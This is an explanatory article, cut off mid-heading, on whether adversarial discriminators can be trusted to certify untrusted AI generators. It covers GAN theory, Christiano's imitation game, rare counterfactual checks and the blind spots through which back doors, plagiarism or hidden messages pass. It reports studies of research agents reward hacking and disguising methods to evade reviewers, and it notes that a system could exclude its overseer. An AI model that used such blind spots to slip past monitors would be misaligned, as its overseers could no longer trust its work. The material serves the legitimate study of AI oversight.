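# Trusted discriminators for judging untrusted AI generators

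## How a generator is trained against a discriminator

A generative adversarial scheme trains one machine-learning model with the help of another. The generator produces outputs such as images, text or code. The discriminator receives a mixture of those outputs and real examples and estimates which are real. Training then adjusts the generator so that its outputs pass for real more often. Researchers first used the method to produce realistic pictures.

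When the real examples are the work of people, the method raises the question of whether an untrusted AI system can become trustworthy by training to pass for a person. It might, because a reliable programmer does not hide back doors in the software she delivers, so AI-written software that no test can tell from hers should not contain any either. The strength of this argument depends on the test, and so on how the discriminator works and what its verdict measures.

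### The adversarial game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, set the scheme up as a game between two neural networks, and compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator takes random numbers as input and turns them into an output, in their experiments a small image such as a handwritten digit or a face. The discriminator takes an image and returns a number D between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image came from the real data. With human work as the real data (the "human samples"), a single quantity V governs the training of both:

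V = average of log D(y) over human samples + average of log(1 − D(y)) over generated outputs

Each logarithm is zero when the discriminator is right with complete confidence, and falls without limit as the discriminator approaches complete confidence in the wrong answer. Training changes the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it. If the discriminator returns 1/2 for everything, V is −log 4, or about −1.386.

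In each round of training, the training program draws a batch of human samples and a batch of generated outputs, and shifts the discriminator's parameters a little in the direction that raises V. It then draws new generated outputs, runs them through the updated discriminator, and shifts the generator's parameters in the direction that lowers V. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for several discriminator steps per generator step but used one, which required the least computation. Training the discriminator to its optimum in every round would have required too much computation and, on a finite set of examples, led to overfitting. They also recommended training the generator to maximise log D instead of minimising log(1 − D). Early in training, the generator's outputs are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with near certainty, so log(1 − D) hardly varies from one bad output to the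 next and gives the generator almost no direction in which to improve. Maximising log D gives a much stronger signal without changing the end point of the game.

The human samples appear only in the discriminator's half of the round. Goodfellow stressed in his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) that the generator learns about the data only through the discriminator. He suggested that the discriminator is more like a teacher than an adversary, since it estimates how the two sources differ and passes the estimate to the generator. This dependence is central to the question of trust, because if a feature of human work makes no difference to the discriminator's output, training does not push the generator to acquire it.

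### The best possible discriminator

Let h(y) be the probability that the human source produces the output y, and g(y) the probability that the generator does. A given y then contributes

h(y) log D(y) + g(y) log(1 − D(y))

to V. A discriminator with no limits on its form can set D separately for every y, so it can maximise each contribution on its own. Setting the derivative to zero gives h/D = g/(1 − D), and solving for D gives the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues proved:

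D\*(y) = h(y) / (h(y) + g(y))

This is also what Bayes' rule gives for the probability that y is human work, if half of all the outputs under judgement are.

A bug might be fixed with a small patch (answer A) or a complete rewrite (answer B). If people give A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, while the generator gives each with probability 0.5, the best discriminator returns 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 for A and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 for B. These scores don't measure quality. B may be a perfectly good answer, but it scores low because the generator gives it more often than people do.

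If the generator's proportions moved to 0.8 and 0.2, the formula would return 1/2 for both answers. In general, D\* is 1/2 wherever g(y) equals h(y), so a discriminator facing two identical distributions can do no better than guess. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted D\* into V and obtained −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when they are equal. Against the best discriminator, the generator therefore minimizes V only by reproducing the human distribution exactly. In the example, V is about −1.285, which is about 0.1 above the minimum of −log 4.

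The proof that training converges needs strong assumptions. Both players must have enough capacity, the discriminator must reach its optimum at each step, and the updates must act directly on the generator's distribution. Real training instead adjusts the parameters of a network of limited size, and Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that they had no guarantee for that case. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, there was no theoretical argument that such games should or should not converge, and in practice they often seemed to oscillate, with the generator moving from one kind of sample to another.

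The tutorial's derivation of D\* also assumes that both sources give every output a probability above zero. Outputs that neither source produces never enter training, so the discriminator's response to them is undefined. This matters little for pictures of digits, but it matters more for a system whose harmful outputs may be too rare to have come up in training.

### How far apart two sources are

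D\* applies to one output at a time. The total variation distance measures the whole gap between two sources. It is half the sum of |h(y) − g(y)| over all outputs, and it is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no output in common. A survey, *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), defines it equivalently as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sources assign to the same event. In the two-answer example, answer A has probability 0.8 under one source and 0.5 under the other, so the distance is 0.3.

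The distance fixes how often a discriminator can be right. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, sets out the standard argument for the case where human and generated texts are equally common. For each text the ideal discriminator names the likelier source, so its errors come from the less likely one, and each text adds half of the smaller of h(y) and g(y) to the error rate. Summed over all texts, the smallest possible error is (1 − distance) / 2, and therefore

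best accuracy on one sample = (1 + distance) / 2

In the example this comes to 0.65. The best rule labels every A human and every B generated, which correctly classifies 80 per cent of the human answers and half of the generated ones. No algorithm can do better, because both sources produce both answers. Schnell cautions that there is no single distribution h of human writing. Schoolchildren, novelists and mathematicians write differently, so "human" always means particular people doing a particular task.

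The limit applies to a single sample, so a generator that is hard to catch on one answer may be easy to catch on many. If a discriminator can examine ten answers from the same source, the best accuracy in the example rises from 65 to about 85 per cent. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that as the number of independent samples grows, the distance between the two collections approaches 1 exponentially fast, provided the sources differ at all.

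All these figures describe the best possible discriminator, and an actual one can do much worse. If a discriminator cannot detect the difference between A and B, it will return 1/2 for both and be right half the time, as it would if the generator had matched human proportions, even though the true distance is still 0.3. A difference between human and generated outputs that a discriminator cannot detect is called a blind spot. Likewise, two sources are indistinguishable to a particular discriminator if it cannot separate them better than chance, but another discriminator might separate them easily.

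### From pictures to words and actions

The original game relies on small adjustments. If a slightly lighter pixel would raise the discriminator's output, training uses calculus to adjust the generator's parameters so that the next image has a slightly lighter pixel. Words can't be adjusted this way, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explained in *SeqGAN*. A "slight change" to a word makes little sense because the vocabulary probably contains no word that corresponds to it.

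*SeqGAN* got round this obstacle with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward, a number that measures how good the result was. Each choice of a word is an action, and the reward for a finished text is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the text is real. The generator learns from this reward, so no gradient has to pass through the words. A half-written text has no such reward, so Yu and colleagues had the generator complete it several times at random and averaged the results.

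*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) extended adversarial training from producing things to choosing actions. The discriminator estimated whether a pair, made up of a situation and the action taken in it, came from an expert or from the imitator. Ho and Ermon reversed the labels, so a high discriminator output D marks the imitator and serves as a cost. They tested the method on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid figure walk. On the harder physical simulations, the imitator almost always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance, and on the humanoid it equalled the expert with every quantity of demonstrations they tried. The experts were themselves programs that had learned from an explicit cost function, but the imitator never had access to that function. This is much of the method's appeal for anyone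 who wants an AI system to act as a decent person would, because they can provide examples of decent behaviour instead of having to define it.

Since 2025, researchers have applied the same design to large language models. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, a commercial model, using its text without access to its internal probabilities. Their discriminator started as a copy of the generator with an extra component that outputs a score. It learned to score GPT-5-Chat's answers, which served as the "real" examples, above the generator's answers to the same prompts. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, used human examples instead, including programmers' bug fixes and stories posted on Reddit. They multiplied the discriminator's score by the result of a verifier,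 such as a set of unit tests, which checks whether the output is correct regardless of who produced it. A bug fix that fails its tests therefore gets a total score of zero, even if it looks human-written.

The mathematics changes little when a discriminator learns from paired comparisons, as in the GPT-5-Chat experiment. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the best score for an answer is then the logarithm of h(y) / g(y), plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a given prompt. In the two-answer example, the scores before adding the constant are 0.47 for A and −0.92 for B, which are the log-odds of the earlier verdicts, 0.615 and 0.286.

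A generator trained on a discriminator's reward can still engage in reward hacking, which means finding outputs that score highly without doing what the designers meant the score to measure. Damani and colleagues induced reward hacking by training a model on a number puzzle with a deliberately flawed verifier. When the verifier was the only source of reward, the model learned to exploit the flaw. When they added a discriminator that had learned from demonstrations, the share of puzzles the model actually solved rose from 20 to 60 per cent, with little exploitation of the flaw. But a discriminator is also fallible, and a generator could learn to exploit its errors in the same way.

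Much then depends on whether the discriminator is frozen, meaning it receives no further updates while the generator trains against it, or co-trained, meaning it keeps learning from the generator's new outputs. In the two-answer example, the first verdict pushes the generator towards A, and the numbers 0.615 and 0.286 don't show that it should stop at 80 per cent.

### Trusted and untrusted

A generator is untrusted here if nobody has established that it behaves well except by testing it with the discriminator. The term doesn't imply that the generator is harmful or has bad intent, but all assurance that it is safe has to come from the discriminator.

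A discriminator is trusted if people have independent grounds to rely on its verdicts about the outputs a particular generator can produce, while that generator is training to pass. A good record on student essays therefore does not make a discriminator trusted on computer code, and high accuracy against last month's generator does not establish how accurate it will be against one that has since trained on its scores. The fact that the generator passed is not evidence that the discriminator is reliable, because the pass is itself one of the verdicts in question.

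There are three main views on training a generator against a discriminator. One is that passing for human is a sound test, because a generator whose outputs cannot be distinguished from people's work will do no more harm than those people would. Another is that the discriminator must be trusted first, because the generator learns about human work only through it and may come to exploit whatever the discriminator misses. The third is that likelihood training should replace the discriminator, because a model that learns to give high probability to human samples has no discriminator to exploit.

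## The view that passing for human is a sound test

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made a detailed case for this view in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* and related essays on the website Arbital, written when Goodfellow's adversarial game was still new. The simplest imitator he considered was a "copycat", which predicts what its user would do in each situation and does the same. Its main attraction, he wrote in *Against mimicry*, is that it "never does anything you wouldn't do". For instance, it would not scheme to take over the world unless its user would do so in its place.

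Christiano nevertheless judged the copycat seriously flawed, because an AI system usually can't copy a person exactly, and its closest imitation may be useless. He imagined a robot learning to stack blocks from a human who succeeds in 95 per cent of trials, in about 3 seconds, and otherwise lets the pile collapse at the second block. The robot needs 10 seconds to stack the blocks but can fail just as the human does, so by many measures of similarity it imitates the human best by failing every time.

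The quantity V from the adversarial game gives the same result. Against the best discriminator, V is 0 if the robot always stacks slowly, since the discriminator can then identify the robot in every trial. V falls to about −0.07 if the robot fails in 5 per cent of trials, as the human does, and to about −0.20 if it fails in all of them. The teacher wants a slow, successful stack, which the human never demonstrates, but training lowers V and so would teach the robot to drop the blocks.

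### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

Christiano's solution was to have the human adapt as well. The scheme in *Mimicry and meeting halfway* involves a person, Hugh, and two AI systems, Arthur the generator and Eva the discriminator. In each round, Hugh and Arthur both attempt a task, such as writing an explanatory document of a given quality, and Eva classifies each output as Hugh's or Arthur's. Nobody has to define success at the task formally.

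Eva is rewarded for guessing correctly, while Arthur is rewarded only for passing for Hugh and receives no separate instruction about the task. Hugh must always achieve the task, but he also tries to make Eva mistake his work for Arthur's. He therefore looks for a way of doing the task that Arthur can manage, whereas in the ordinary game the real examples are fixed, however hard they are to copy. This helps when producing a good output is much harder than recognising one. In the blocks example, Hugh would slow down to 10 seconds and take care not to drop any blocks, and Arthur could then match him.

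The game ends when Eva can't tell Hugh and Arthur apart, Hugh can't do the task while looking like Arthur, or Arthur can't look like Hugh.

### What Arthur can learn

Christiano argued that the game can teach Arthur any task within the "intersection" of Hugh and Arthur. Roughly, this is an imaginary system with only the abilities they share, and it may be much weaker than either. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, then both can move but the intersection can't. More exactly, the intersection can achieve a task if Hugh and Arthur can each achieve it in such a way that Eva can't tell them apart.

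The argument supposes that the game has settled and Arthur still fails at the task, while Hugh always succeeds. If Eva can learn to tell success from failure, which Christiano assumed, then Eva can tell Hugh from Arthur. Eva's classifier also divides all the successful ways of doing the task into a set H, which it labels as Hugh's, and a set A, which it labels as Arthur's. Arthur can't find any method in H, or it would use that method and pass for Hugh. Hugh can't find any method in A, or he would use it and pass for Arthur. So Arthur fails to learn the task only if Eva can learn a division where Hugh can't find a method in A and Arthur can't find one in H.

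This reasoning assumes that the game settles, which the theory of adversarial training does not guarantee. It also assumes that Eva can recognise failure. Otherwise, Arthur could pass with an output that only resembles Hugh's. Because the definition is relative to Eva, a more observant Eva makes the intersection smaller. If she notices sentence rhythm, for example, Hugh and Arthur must find a rhythm they can both produce. A less observant Eva makes the task easier to teach but misses more.

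*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* illustrates the scheme with a video game. The designers want an AI player to score as highly as possible without doing anything a human player wouldn't do, and the score is one of the features that Eva can observe. The human sometimes collects a star, which the AI player can't learn to do. Eva may then treat any player who collects a star as human. If training rewards the AI player for collecting stars, it may score very few points, even though it could have matched the human's score by other means.

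Under Christiano's proposal, Hugh, the human expert, finds out what Eva is relying on. He can try different ways of playing and see which ones Eva classifies as human, or, if Eva is a simple weighted sum of features, he can read the weights. He then plays for the highest score he can get without collecting stars. The designers retrain Eva on the new games and repeat the process. Eva's rule put star-collecting games in H and all others in A. It stopped being a barrier as soon as Hugh could score well without stars, but it would have remained one if his score had depended on them.

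Christiano expected most cases to be harder than this. A human and an AI player may follow different kinds of paths through the game world, and a person may be unable to move as the AI does. He suggested that the human could direct an AI-controlled character with instructions such as "move to point X", which might reproduce much of the human's skill without looking distinctively human. He also suggested using a computer to search for a path close to the human's that Eva would misclassify.

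### Why Arthur should be safe

So far the argument concerns only whether Arthur can learn the task. The argument for the safety of the result, also in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, has four steps:

1. The game never rewards Arthur or Eva for their effects on the world. Eva's reward depends on its guesses, and Arthur's depends on Eva's guesses. Only Hugh chooses his outputs for what they will accomplish.
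2. A carefully engineered catastrophe is therefore much less likely than it would be if an AI system were pursuing some result in the world.
3. Hugh is very unlikely to take any action with catastrophic consequences.
4. If Eva can recognise catastrophic consequences, it can treat them as a sign that Arthur chose the action. Arthur would lose the round by choosing such an action, so it has an incentive to avoid them.

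Christiano added that the operators could reject any action that Eva rates as probably Arthur's. Eva would then act as a filter as well as a source of training.

The first two steps require little of Eva, but they assume that training leaves Arthur with no aims beyond winning the game, which nobody has established for an untrusted generator.

The fourth step requires much more. Eva must be able to predict an action's consequences by examining it before anyone carries it out. For software, this could mean finding a hidden back door in a program that otherwise works perfectly. Eva must also use this ability. It is rewarded for correct guesses, so if an easier clue such as layout already separates Hugh's programs from Arthur's, Eva gains little by searching for back doors. However, Arthur should learn to remove the easy clues, which would give Eva more reason to look for the difficult ones.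 But if catastrophic outputs are too rare to have appeared in training, Eva's response to the first one depends on how well it generalises. The main objection to the view is that Eva may miss the differences that matter.

### Occasional checks in everyday use

Playing the full game for every decision would take too much of Hugh's time, so Christiano described a version for everyday use. Arthur proposes an action, and the system usually carries it out immediately. Occasionally the system calls in Hugh before acting, either at random or because another AI system flags a possible mistake. Hugh studies the situation without seeing Arthur's proposal. He can question Eva, which has not seen the proposal either, to learn how it is likely to judge, and he can get help from other AI systems. He then proposes an action that reflects what he wants Arthur to do and that Eva is likely to mistake for Arthur's.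 Eva receives both proposals and guesses which is which. Eva gains 1 point and Arthur loses 1 point if the guess is correct, and the reverse happens if it is wrong.

Arthur chooses the action with the highest expected score, assuming that a check will take place. Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop*, which describes a simpler form of this oversight, gives 0.001 per cent, or one decision in 100,000, as an example of how often a system might consult a person. Christiano saw reason to keep the figure above zero, because overseers need practice and a system with a weak understanding of people needs regular examples of their judgments. With so few consultations, one person could supervise thousands of machines and spend hours on a decision that a machine had made in seconds.

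*Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* explains why rare checks could be enough. AI systems often go wrong after release because the situations they meet differ from those in their training. With counterfactual oversight, any decision may become a training example, chosen at random only after the system has made it. As long as the system can't predict which decisions will be chosen, it can't limit its good behaviour to those, so good behaviour in the checked cases should mean good behaviour in the others.

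Random checks work well for common mistakes and less well for rare ones. At one check per 100,000 actions, a system that takes a million actions gets about ten checks, which would probably miss a mistake that occurs once in a million actions. The checks also stop few harmful actions directly, so nearly all the protection has to come from what Arthur has learned. Christiano also acknowledged that any form of oversight requires the system's cooperation. A flexible system that wanted to exclude its human overseer would have many opportunities to do so, and random checks do not fundamentally change that.

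### The resemblance to apprenticeship learning

Christiano's scheme closely resembles an older method, described in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004). The paper begins with how hard it is to specify good driving. A driver balances speed against a safe following distance, the nearness of pedestrians and much else, and even a competent driver can't say exactly how much weight to give each. Abbeel and Ng therefore had a program learn from an expert's demonstrations, assuming that the expert's unstated goal was a weighted sum of features the program could measure.

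A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Let μ(π) be the list of average feature totals that π produces over time, with later moments counting for less. If w is the list of weights, the value of π is w · μ(π), the sum of the totals after each is multiplied by its weight. The algorithm starts with an arbitrary policy. In each round, it finds the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy found so far by the largest margin, then uses reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is no larger than a small number ε.

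At that point some random mixture of the policies has feature totals within a distance ε of the expert's. For any weights whose length ‖w‖ is at most 1, it follows that

|w · μ(mixture) − w · μ(expert)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(mixture) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The mixture therefore performs almost as well as the expert by the expert's own standard, although the program may never identify that standard. Abbeel and Ng also proved that the algorithm always stops, after a number of rounds that depends on the number of features and on ε. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* later extended the approach to large continuous environments, but its method is guaranteed to converge only to a local minimum.

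In Christiano's comparison, the expert is Hugh, the search for weights is Eva, and the reinforcement learning is Arthur. He called the correspondence "essentially perfect" apart from two simplifying assumptions in the older work. The first is that the expert's goal is a weighted sum of the given features, so an Eva that considers only such sums will notice every difference that matters. The second is that the learner can optimise any such goal as well as the human can, so Arthur can always find a policy that passes. Christiano was mainly interested in cases where the second assumption fails, and in those cases he had Hugh adapt.

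The first assumption limits the safety argument. Abbeel and Ng showed that if the expert's goal includes something the features leave out, the learner's performance can fall short of the expert's in proportion to the largest omission. Their guarantee therefore weakens gradually as Eva's features miss more of the goal, but it is of little use if they omit what distinguishes a safe program from a dangerous one.

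The older algorithm compares the expert with every earlier policy, not just the latest, which also shows how Eva should train. Christiano explained that if Eva trained only against Arthur's current strategy, the two could cycle through strategies indefinitely, with Eva losing every time. One remedy is to train Eva against all of Arthur's strategies so far, weighted equally, and to reward Eva for being less predictable. He also thought sufficiently capable systems could play sensibly from the start by anticipating each other's strategies, so they would need far fewer rounds with a human.

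### What the scheme requires

Christiano noted that experiments with adversarial networks had shown that it is important to keep Eva and Arthur about equally strong. Arthur gets too weak a signal to learn from when Eva is far ahead, as in the early rounds of the ordinary game, and can pass without becoming more like Hugh when Eva is far behind.

Hugh also has to understand Eva well enough to know what would make his work look like Arthur's. The essay suggests three ways: detailed feedback that lets Hugh learn by trial and error, a discriminator whose workings people can inspect, or an Eva trained to explain its judgments. *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* describes this as a new kind of transparency, and Christiano thought it would be hard to know how difficult this is without trying. Even a perfect understanding of Eva would not help if the AI system can do the task only with techniques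 that no human can imitate.

Eva may also have more difficulty judging single steps than whole performances. In a board game, a classifier may easily tell a winning sequence of moves from a losing one but be unable to tell a good move from a bad one, because a move's value depends on everything that follows. Christiano proposed that Hugh and Arthur explain why each step is desirable, which would give Eva more to judge. This would require more elaborate human samples, and he already expected collecting suitable data to be a major expense.

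Christiano thought the most important problem was that learning to imitate a person is often harder than learning to do the task by other means, as *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* concedes. A chess program, for example, can win without playing like any human. He did not expect this problem to become radically worse as AI systems improved, and he thought it would do less harm than other failures. *How common is imitation?* (Christiano, 2016) pointed out that much of machine learning already consisted of imitation, since systems for recognising objects copied the people who labelled the pictures and translation systems copied human translators. He saw a danger that such methods might stop working and that developers would then replace or supplement them with something else. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) listed the effective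 imitation of humans at complex and difficult tasks among eight open research problems.

### Going beyond human ability

Many safety researchers had shown little interest in imitation because it seemed unable to exceed human performance. Christiano replied that the person Arthur imitates can use AI systems. *Elaborations on apprenticeship learning* gives the example of a human chess player who might have one assistant that evaluates moves and another that identifies the important considerations in a position. Arthur learns to imitate the whole team, which plays better than the human would alone. The next human player can then use Arthur as an assistant, and a better Arthur can learn from that team. The assistants can learn their jobs the same way, from humans who have assistants of their own.

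In principle this process, which Christiano called bootstrapping, could continue well past human ability. But he observed that in some domains it would amount to ordinary reinforcement learning with an unnecessary and expensive human in the middle. A convincing demonstration would need a task in which the human contributed enough to justify the cost. He suspected that the approach could make full use of AI systems' abilities, but called this "a big open question".

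Bootstrapping also changes the safety argument, which relied on Hugh not causing a catastrophe. If Hugh acts on the advice of AI assistants, his outputs are safe only if he can recognise bad advice or the assistants are trustworthy. If the assistants are earlier versions of Arthur, they are trusted because of the verdicts of earlier versions of Eva, so a harmful habit that one Eva missed could enter the examples the next Arthur learns from.

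## The view that the discriminator must be trusted first

An AI system that really behaved as a careful person does might well be safe. People who want a trusted discriminator first can accept this. Their objection is that a pass is weak evidence of such behaviour unless there are already good grounds to rely on the discriminator. The argument has four steps:

1. Training rewards the generator only for the discriminator's verdict.
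2. If a difference between human and generated outputs doesn't affect the verdict, the generator gains nothing by removing it, so training has no tendency to correct it.
3. The difference may therefore remain in a generator that passes every time.
4. So a pass gives people no more reason to trust the generator than they already have to trust the discriminator.

Let s(y) stand for everything about an output y that affects the discriminator's verdict. Outputs with the same s(y) get the same score, so two generators that produce the values of s(y) with the same frequencies earn the same average reward, even if one writes sound programs and the other writes programs with back doors. To pass, a generator has to match the human frequencies of s(y), which is easier than matching the human distribution h(y).

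### A discriminator that knows only grammar

Taylor and colleagues gave an early published statement of the problem in 2016. They thought an AI system could plausibly be safe in pursuing the goal of doing what a trusted person would have done, given time to think. The difficulty was finding a measurable score that rises as the imitation improves. They imagined a question-answering system that learns from a large collection of one person's earlier answers. Goodfellow's adversarial method was one possible way to train it, but they warned that it could fail if the discriminator was not capable enough. A discriminator that can judge grammar but not content would train the system to give grammatical answers, whether or not they were correct.

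The same concern appears in an undated Alignment Forum post, *a possible training procedure for human imitators*. The post credits Christiano with observing a weakness in the imitation game, which is that an imitator can easily change its output in an important way without the other system detecting it.

A discriminator can miss a large difference between human and generated answers. Suppose that people and the generator both write grammatically in 95 per cent of their answers, but people are correct 90 per cent of the time and the generator only 10 per cent. If human and generated answers are equally common, a discriminator that registers only grammar can do no better than chance, because the proportion of grammatical answers is the same in both sources. V is then −1.386, the same value as for a perfect imitation.

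A discriminator that also recognises correct answers can label those human and the rest generated. This rule correctly classifies 90 per cent of the human answers and 90 per cent of the generated ones, and no rule is more accurate if grammar and correctness are unrelated. The best such discriminator returns 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for an incorrect one, which makes V about −0.65. The generator can now lower V by giving more correct answers. Under the grammar-only discriminator, it could have gone from 10 to 90 per cent correct without changing its score.

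A generator won't necessarily behave badly wherever the discriminator can't detect it. In this example, the generator was already giving wrong answers, and the blind spot only left them uncorrected. A generator that started out 90 per cent correct would get the same score and might well stay that accurate. Bad behaviour needs some other cause, such as a lack of ability, a habit from earlier training, an aim of the generator's own, or a reward for something that bad behaviour helps to achieve. Nobody has ruled out these causes for an untrusted generator.

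### A blind spot in an image generator

Many AI-generated pictures, for example, look flawless to people but differ from photographs in their finest detail, where brightness changes sharply over a few pixels. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) describes this difference as pervasive and hard to avoid. A program that measures how much detail a picture has at each scale can often detect the difference easily.

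Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *SSD-GAN*, traced part of the problem to the discriminator. They took 1,000 real images, altered the strength of their fine detail, and gave them to the discriminator of the image generator StyleGAN. Its average output hardly changed unless they altered the detail across a wide range of scales. They argued that this happens because the discriminator repeatedly shrinks an image as it processes it, and each step blurs or garbles the finest detail. The generator is then penalized little for getting that detail wrong.

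To correct this, they added a small classifier that uses only the strength of an image's detail at each scale, and averaged its estimate with the original discriminator's. They trained the new system on 70,000 photographs of faces. The difference in detail between real and generated images became much smaller, although some distortion remained at the finest scales. Standard measures of picture quality also improved.

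This supports the second step of the argument, but the discriminator was probably not the only cause. *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (2021) found that common methods of enlarging an image inside the generator also bias the generator towards producing too little fine detail. The discriminator in those experiments had no such bias, though it gave better guidance where the detail was strong. A better discriminator can therefore guide a generator towards better images, but the generator may still be unable to improve fully.

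### The plagiarised novel

Choosing a discriminator that is cleverer than the generator isn't enough, although a more capable one would presumably have fewer blind spots. Taylor and colleagues explained why, using the example of an AI system that learns to write original novels from a collection of human ones. Even if the system is much less intelligent than the person judging it, it can copy a novel and reword it by some simple scheme, and a text search may then find nothing. The judge would recognise the copying at once with the two books side by side, but first has to know which book to look for.

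This is an example of the informed oversight problem, the problem of how an overseer can know enough about a system's work to reward it correctly. Even a clever overseer can fail, because some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect. More generally, jessicat (2016) explains in *Informed oversight* that rewards work as intended if the overseer's estimate of an output's value is at least as good as any estimate the weaker system could make. But the weaker system may have had thoughts while producing the output that never occurred to the overseer, such as which book it was copying in the case of the novel.

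The judge has to give an original novel and an undetectable copy of equal quality the same score. A high score rewards plagiarism, and a low one fails to reward honest work. If the judge rewards polished prose, training may even teach a weak author to plagiarise, rather than just fail to correct an existing habit, because copying is the easiest way for the author to produce such prose.

A lightly reworded novel is even harder for a discriminator in an adversarial scheme to catch than for a literary critic. The discriminator has to decide whether a person or the generator produced the text, and the features that make the copy look human are genuine because a person wrote most of it.

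Some tasks are easier to judge. In a Sudoku puzzle, the solver fills a grid with digits so that none repeats in any row, column or box. Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives Sudoku as a case where the adversarial method works well. If people always solve the puzzle and the generator can't, the discriminator only has to check the finished grid. In jessicat's version, however, the system finds a complete solution and gives the overseer only part of it. If the puzzle has many solutions, the overseer may be able to find one and still not know whether the partial grid belongs to any of them.

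The system could settle the matter by supplying the rest of the grid. A comment on Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that this remedy isn't always available, because there may be a short proof that an output is bad but no short proof that it is good. Plagiarism seems to be such a case. Producing the original book proves the copying, but an honest author has no comparably simple way to prove that no such book exists. Messages hidden in ordinary-looking outputs pose the same difficulty, because a discriminator may be unable to find them without the key. Proposed remedies include giving the overseer access to the generator's workings. Theorems on limited discriminators state precisely how much a given discriminator can miss.

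### Four conditions for trust

These cases suggest that, beyond high accuracy, a discriminator needs competence, the right target, robustness and independence before its verdict can support trust in a generator.

A discriminator is competent if it can detect the differences that matter in the outputs this particular generator can produce. The grammar-only discriminator is not competent in this sense. Neither is a brilliant critic who doesn't know the book that the generator copied, because competence depends on relevant knowledge as well as general intelligence.

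A discriminator has the right target if its verdict depends on what people care about rather than on something that accompanies it. Taylor and colleagues repeat a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to distinguish types of bugs on microscope slides. It was remarkably accurate, but the laboratory had prepared the slides for different types on different days, and the classifier was telling the types apart by the size of the bubbles in the slides. Eva would have the same fault if it distinguished Hugh's programs from Arthur's by their layout instead of checking for back doors.

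A discriminator is robust if its verdicts stay accurate while the generator is trained to pass. Spam filters can fail at this because spammers adapt their messages to how the filters work.

*Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports a similar effect when AI research agents repeatedly revised their work to get past reviewers. Later attempts contained more disguised methods than the first ones. Over the same number of rounds, the agents evaded review more often when reviewers gave detailed feedback than when they gave only a generic rejection. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of detailed feedback, since the agents also kept a history of earlier attempts. But it suggests that feedback meant to improve the work can help an agent learn what reviewers will miss.

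Human judges can fail in this way too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that a tired overseer may approve a plan because its explanation is fluent. If developers then train the system on such approvals, it may learn to produce work that weakens the overseer's judgment further. The paper argues that this feedback loop is possible but does not demonstrate it experimentally. Still, the risk means that replacing the discriminator with a person would not by itself ensure robustness.

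Independence means the discriminator does not share the generator's faults or aims. Suppose two discriminators each miss 10 per cent of back doors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1 per cent of back doors get past both, but if they make exactly the same mistakes, 10 per cent still do. A discriminator that began as a copy of the generator, as in the GPT-5-Chat experiment, may have inherited its faults. Shared aims would be worse, because a discriminator that wanted the back door to go through could detect it and approve the program anyway.

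In the research-agent experiments, a second panel that shared no members with the first reviewed 56 evasions the first had cleared, and it cleared 44 of them (about 79 per cent). Using a panel with different members evidently gave limited protection. But this does not prove that the panels shared faults, because work that deceives one panel may be hard for any panel to judge.

A pass can be misleading if the discriminator fails even one of these conditions. For example, a discriminator might detect every back door in today's programs but lose that ability once the generator learns to write them differently. It might also judge style robustly but never examine what the program does.

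### When an imperfect discriminator is enough

Defenders of adversarial training can reply that no judge is perfect, and that an imperfect discriminator still improves the generator on every quality it can detect. Suppose only 60 per cent of the answers from the generator in the earlier example had been grammatical at the start. The best grammar-only discriminator would return 0.61 for a grammatical answer and 0.11 for an ungrammatical one, which would clearly reward the generator for writing grammatically. If training succeeded, 95 per cent of its answers would be grammatical, which would make them easier to read even if they were no more accurate than before.

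The reply is correct, and such an improvement is enough for many purposes. Magazine readers lose nothing if an illustration has slightly unnatural detail they can't see. Someone who wants clearer answers can use the grammar-only discriminator if a verifier separately checks whether the answers are correct. An imperfect discriminator may also be acceptable if its mistakes are easy to find and fix later and the generator has not learned to hide them.

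A discriminator that misses some faults is not enough when people treat its approval as their only evidence that a program has no serious fault. Improvement in the program's visible features is little evidence about a back door that the discriminator can't detect, and may even make the program look more trustworthy. Taylor and colleagues had in mind a system that would, after some period, make no significant mistakes at all. They also thought that a safety method should not depend in the long term on the system's failure to think of a particular strategy. By this demanding standard, a generator that could do harm through a known blind spot would be unsafe even if it had never done so.

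## The view that likelihood should replace the discriminator

Another way to avoid a discriminator's blind spots is to train without one. In likelihood training, the training program gives the model a question that a person has already answered, computes the probability the model assigns to that person's answer, and adjusts the model to raise it. Producing outputs that merely look human can't raise this probability, because it doesn't depend on anything the model writes.

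### The log score

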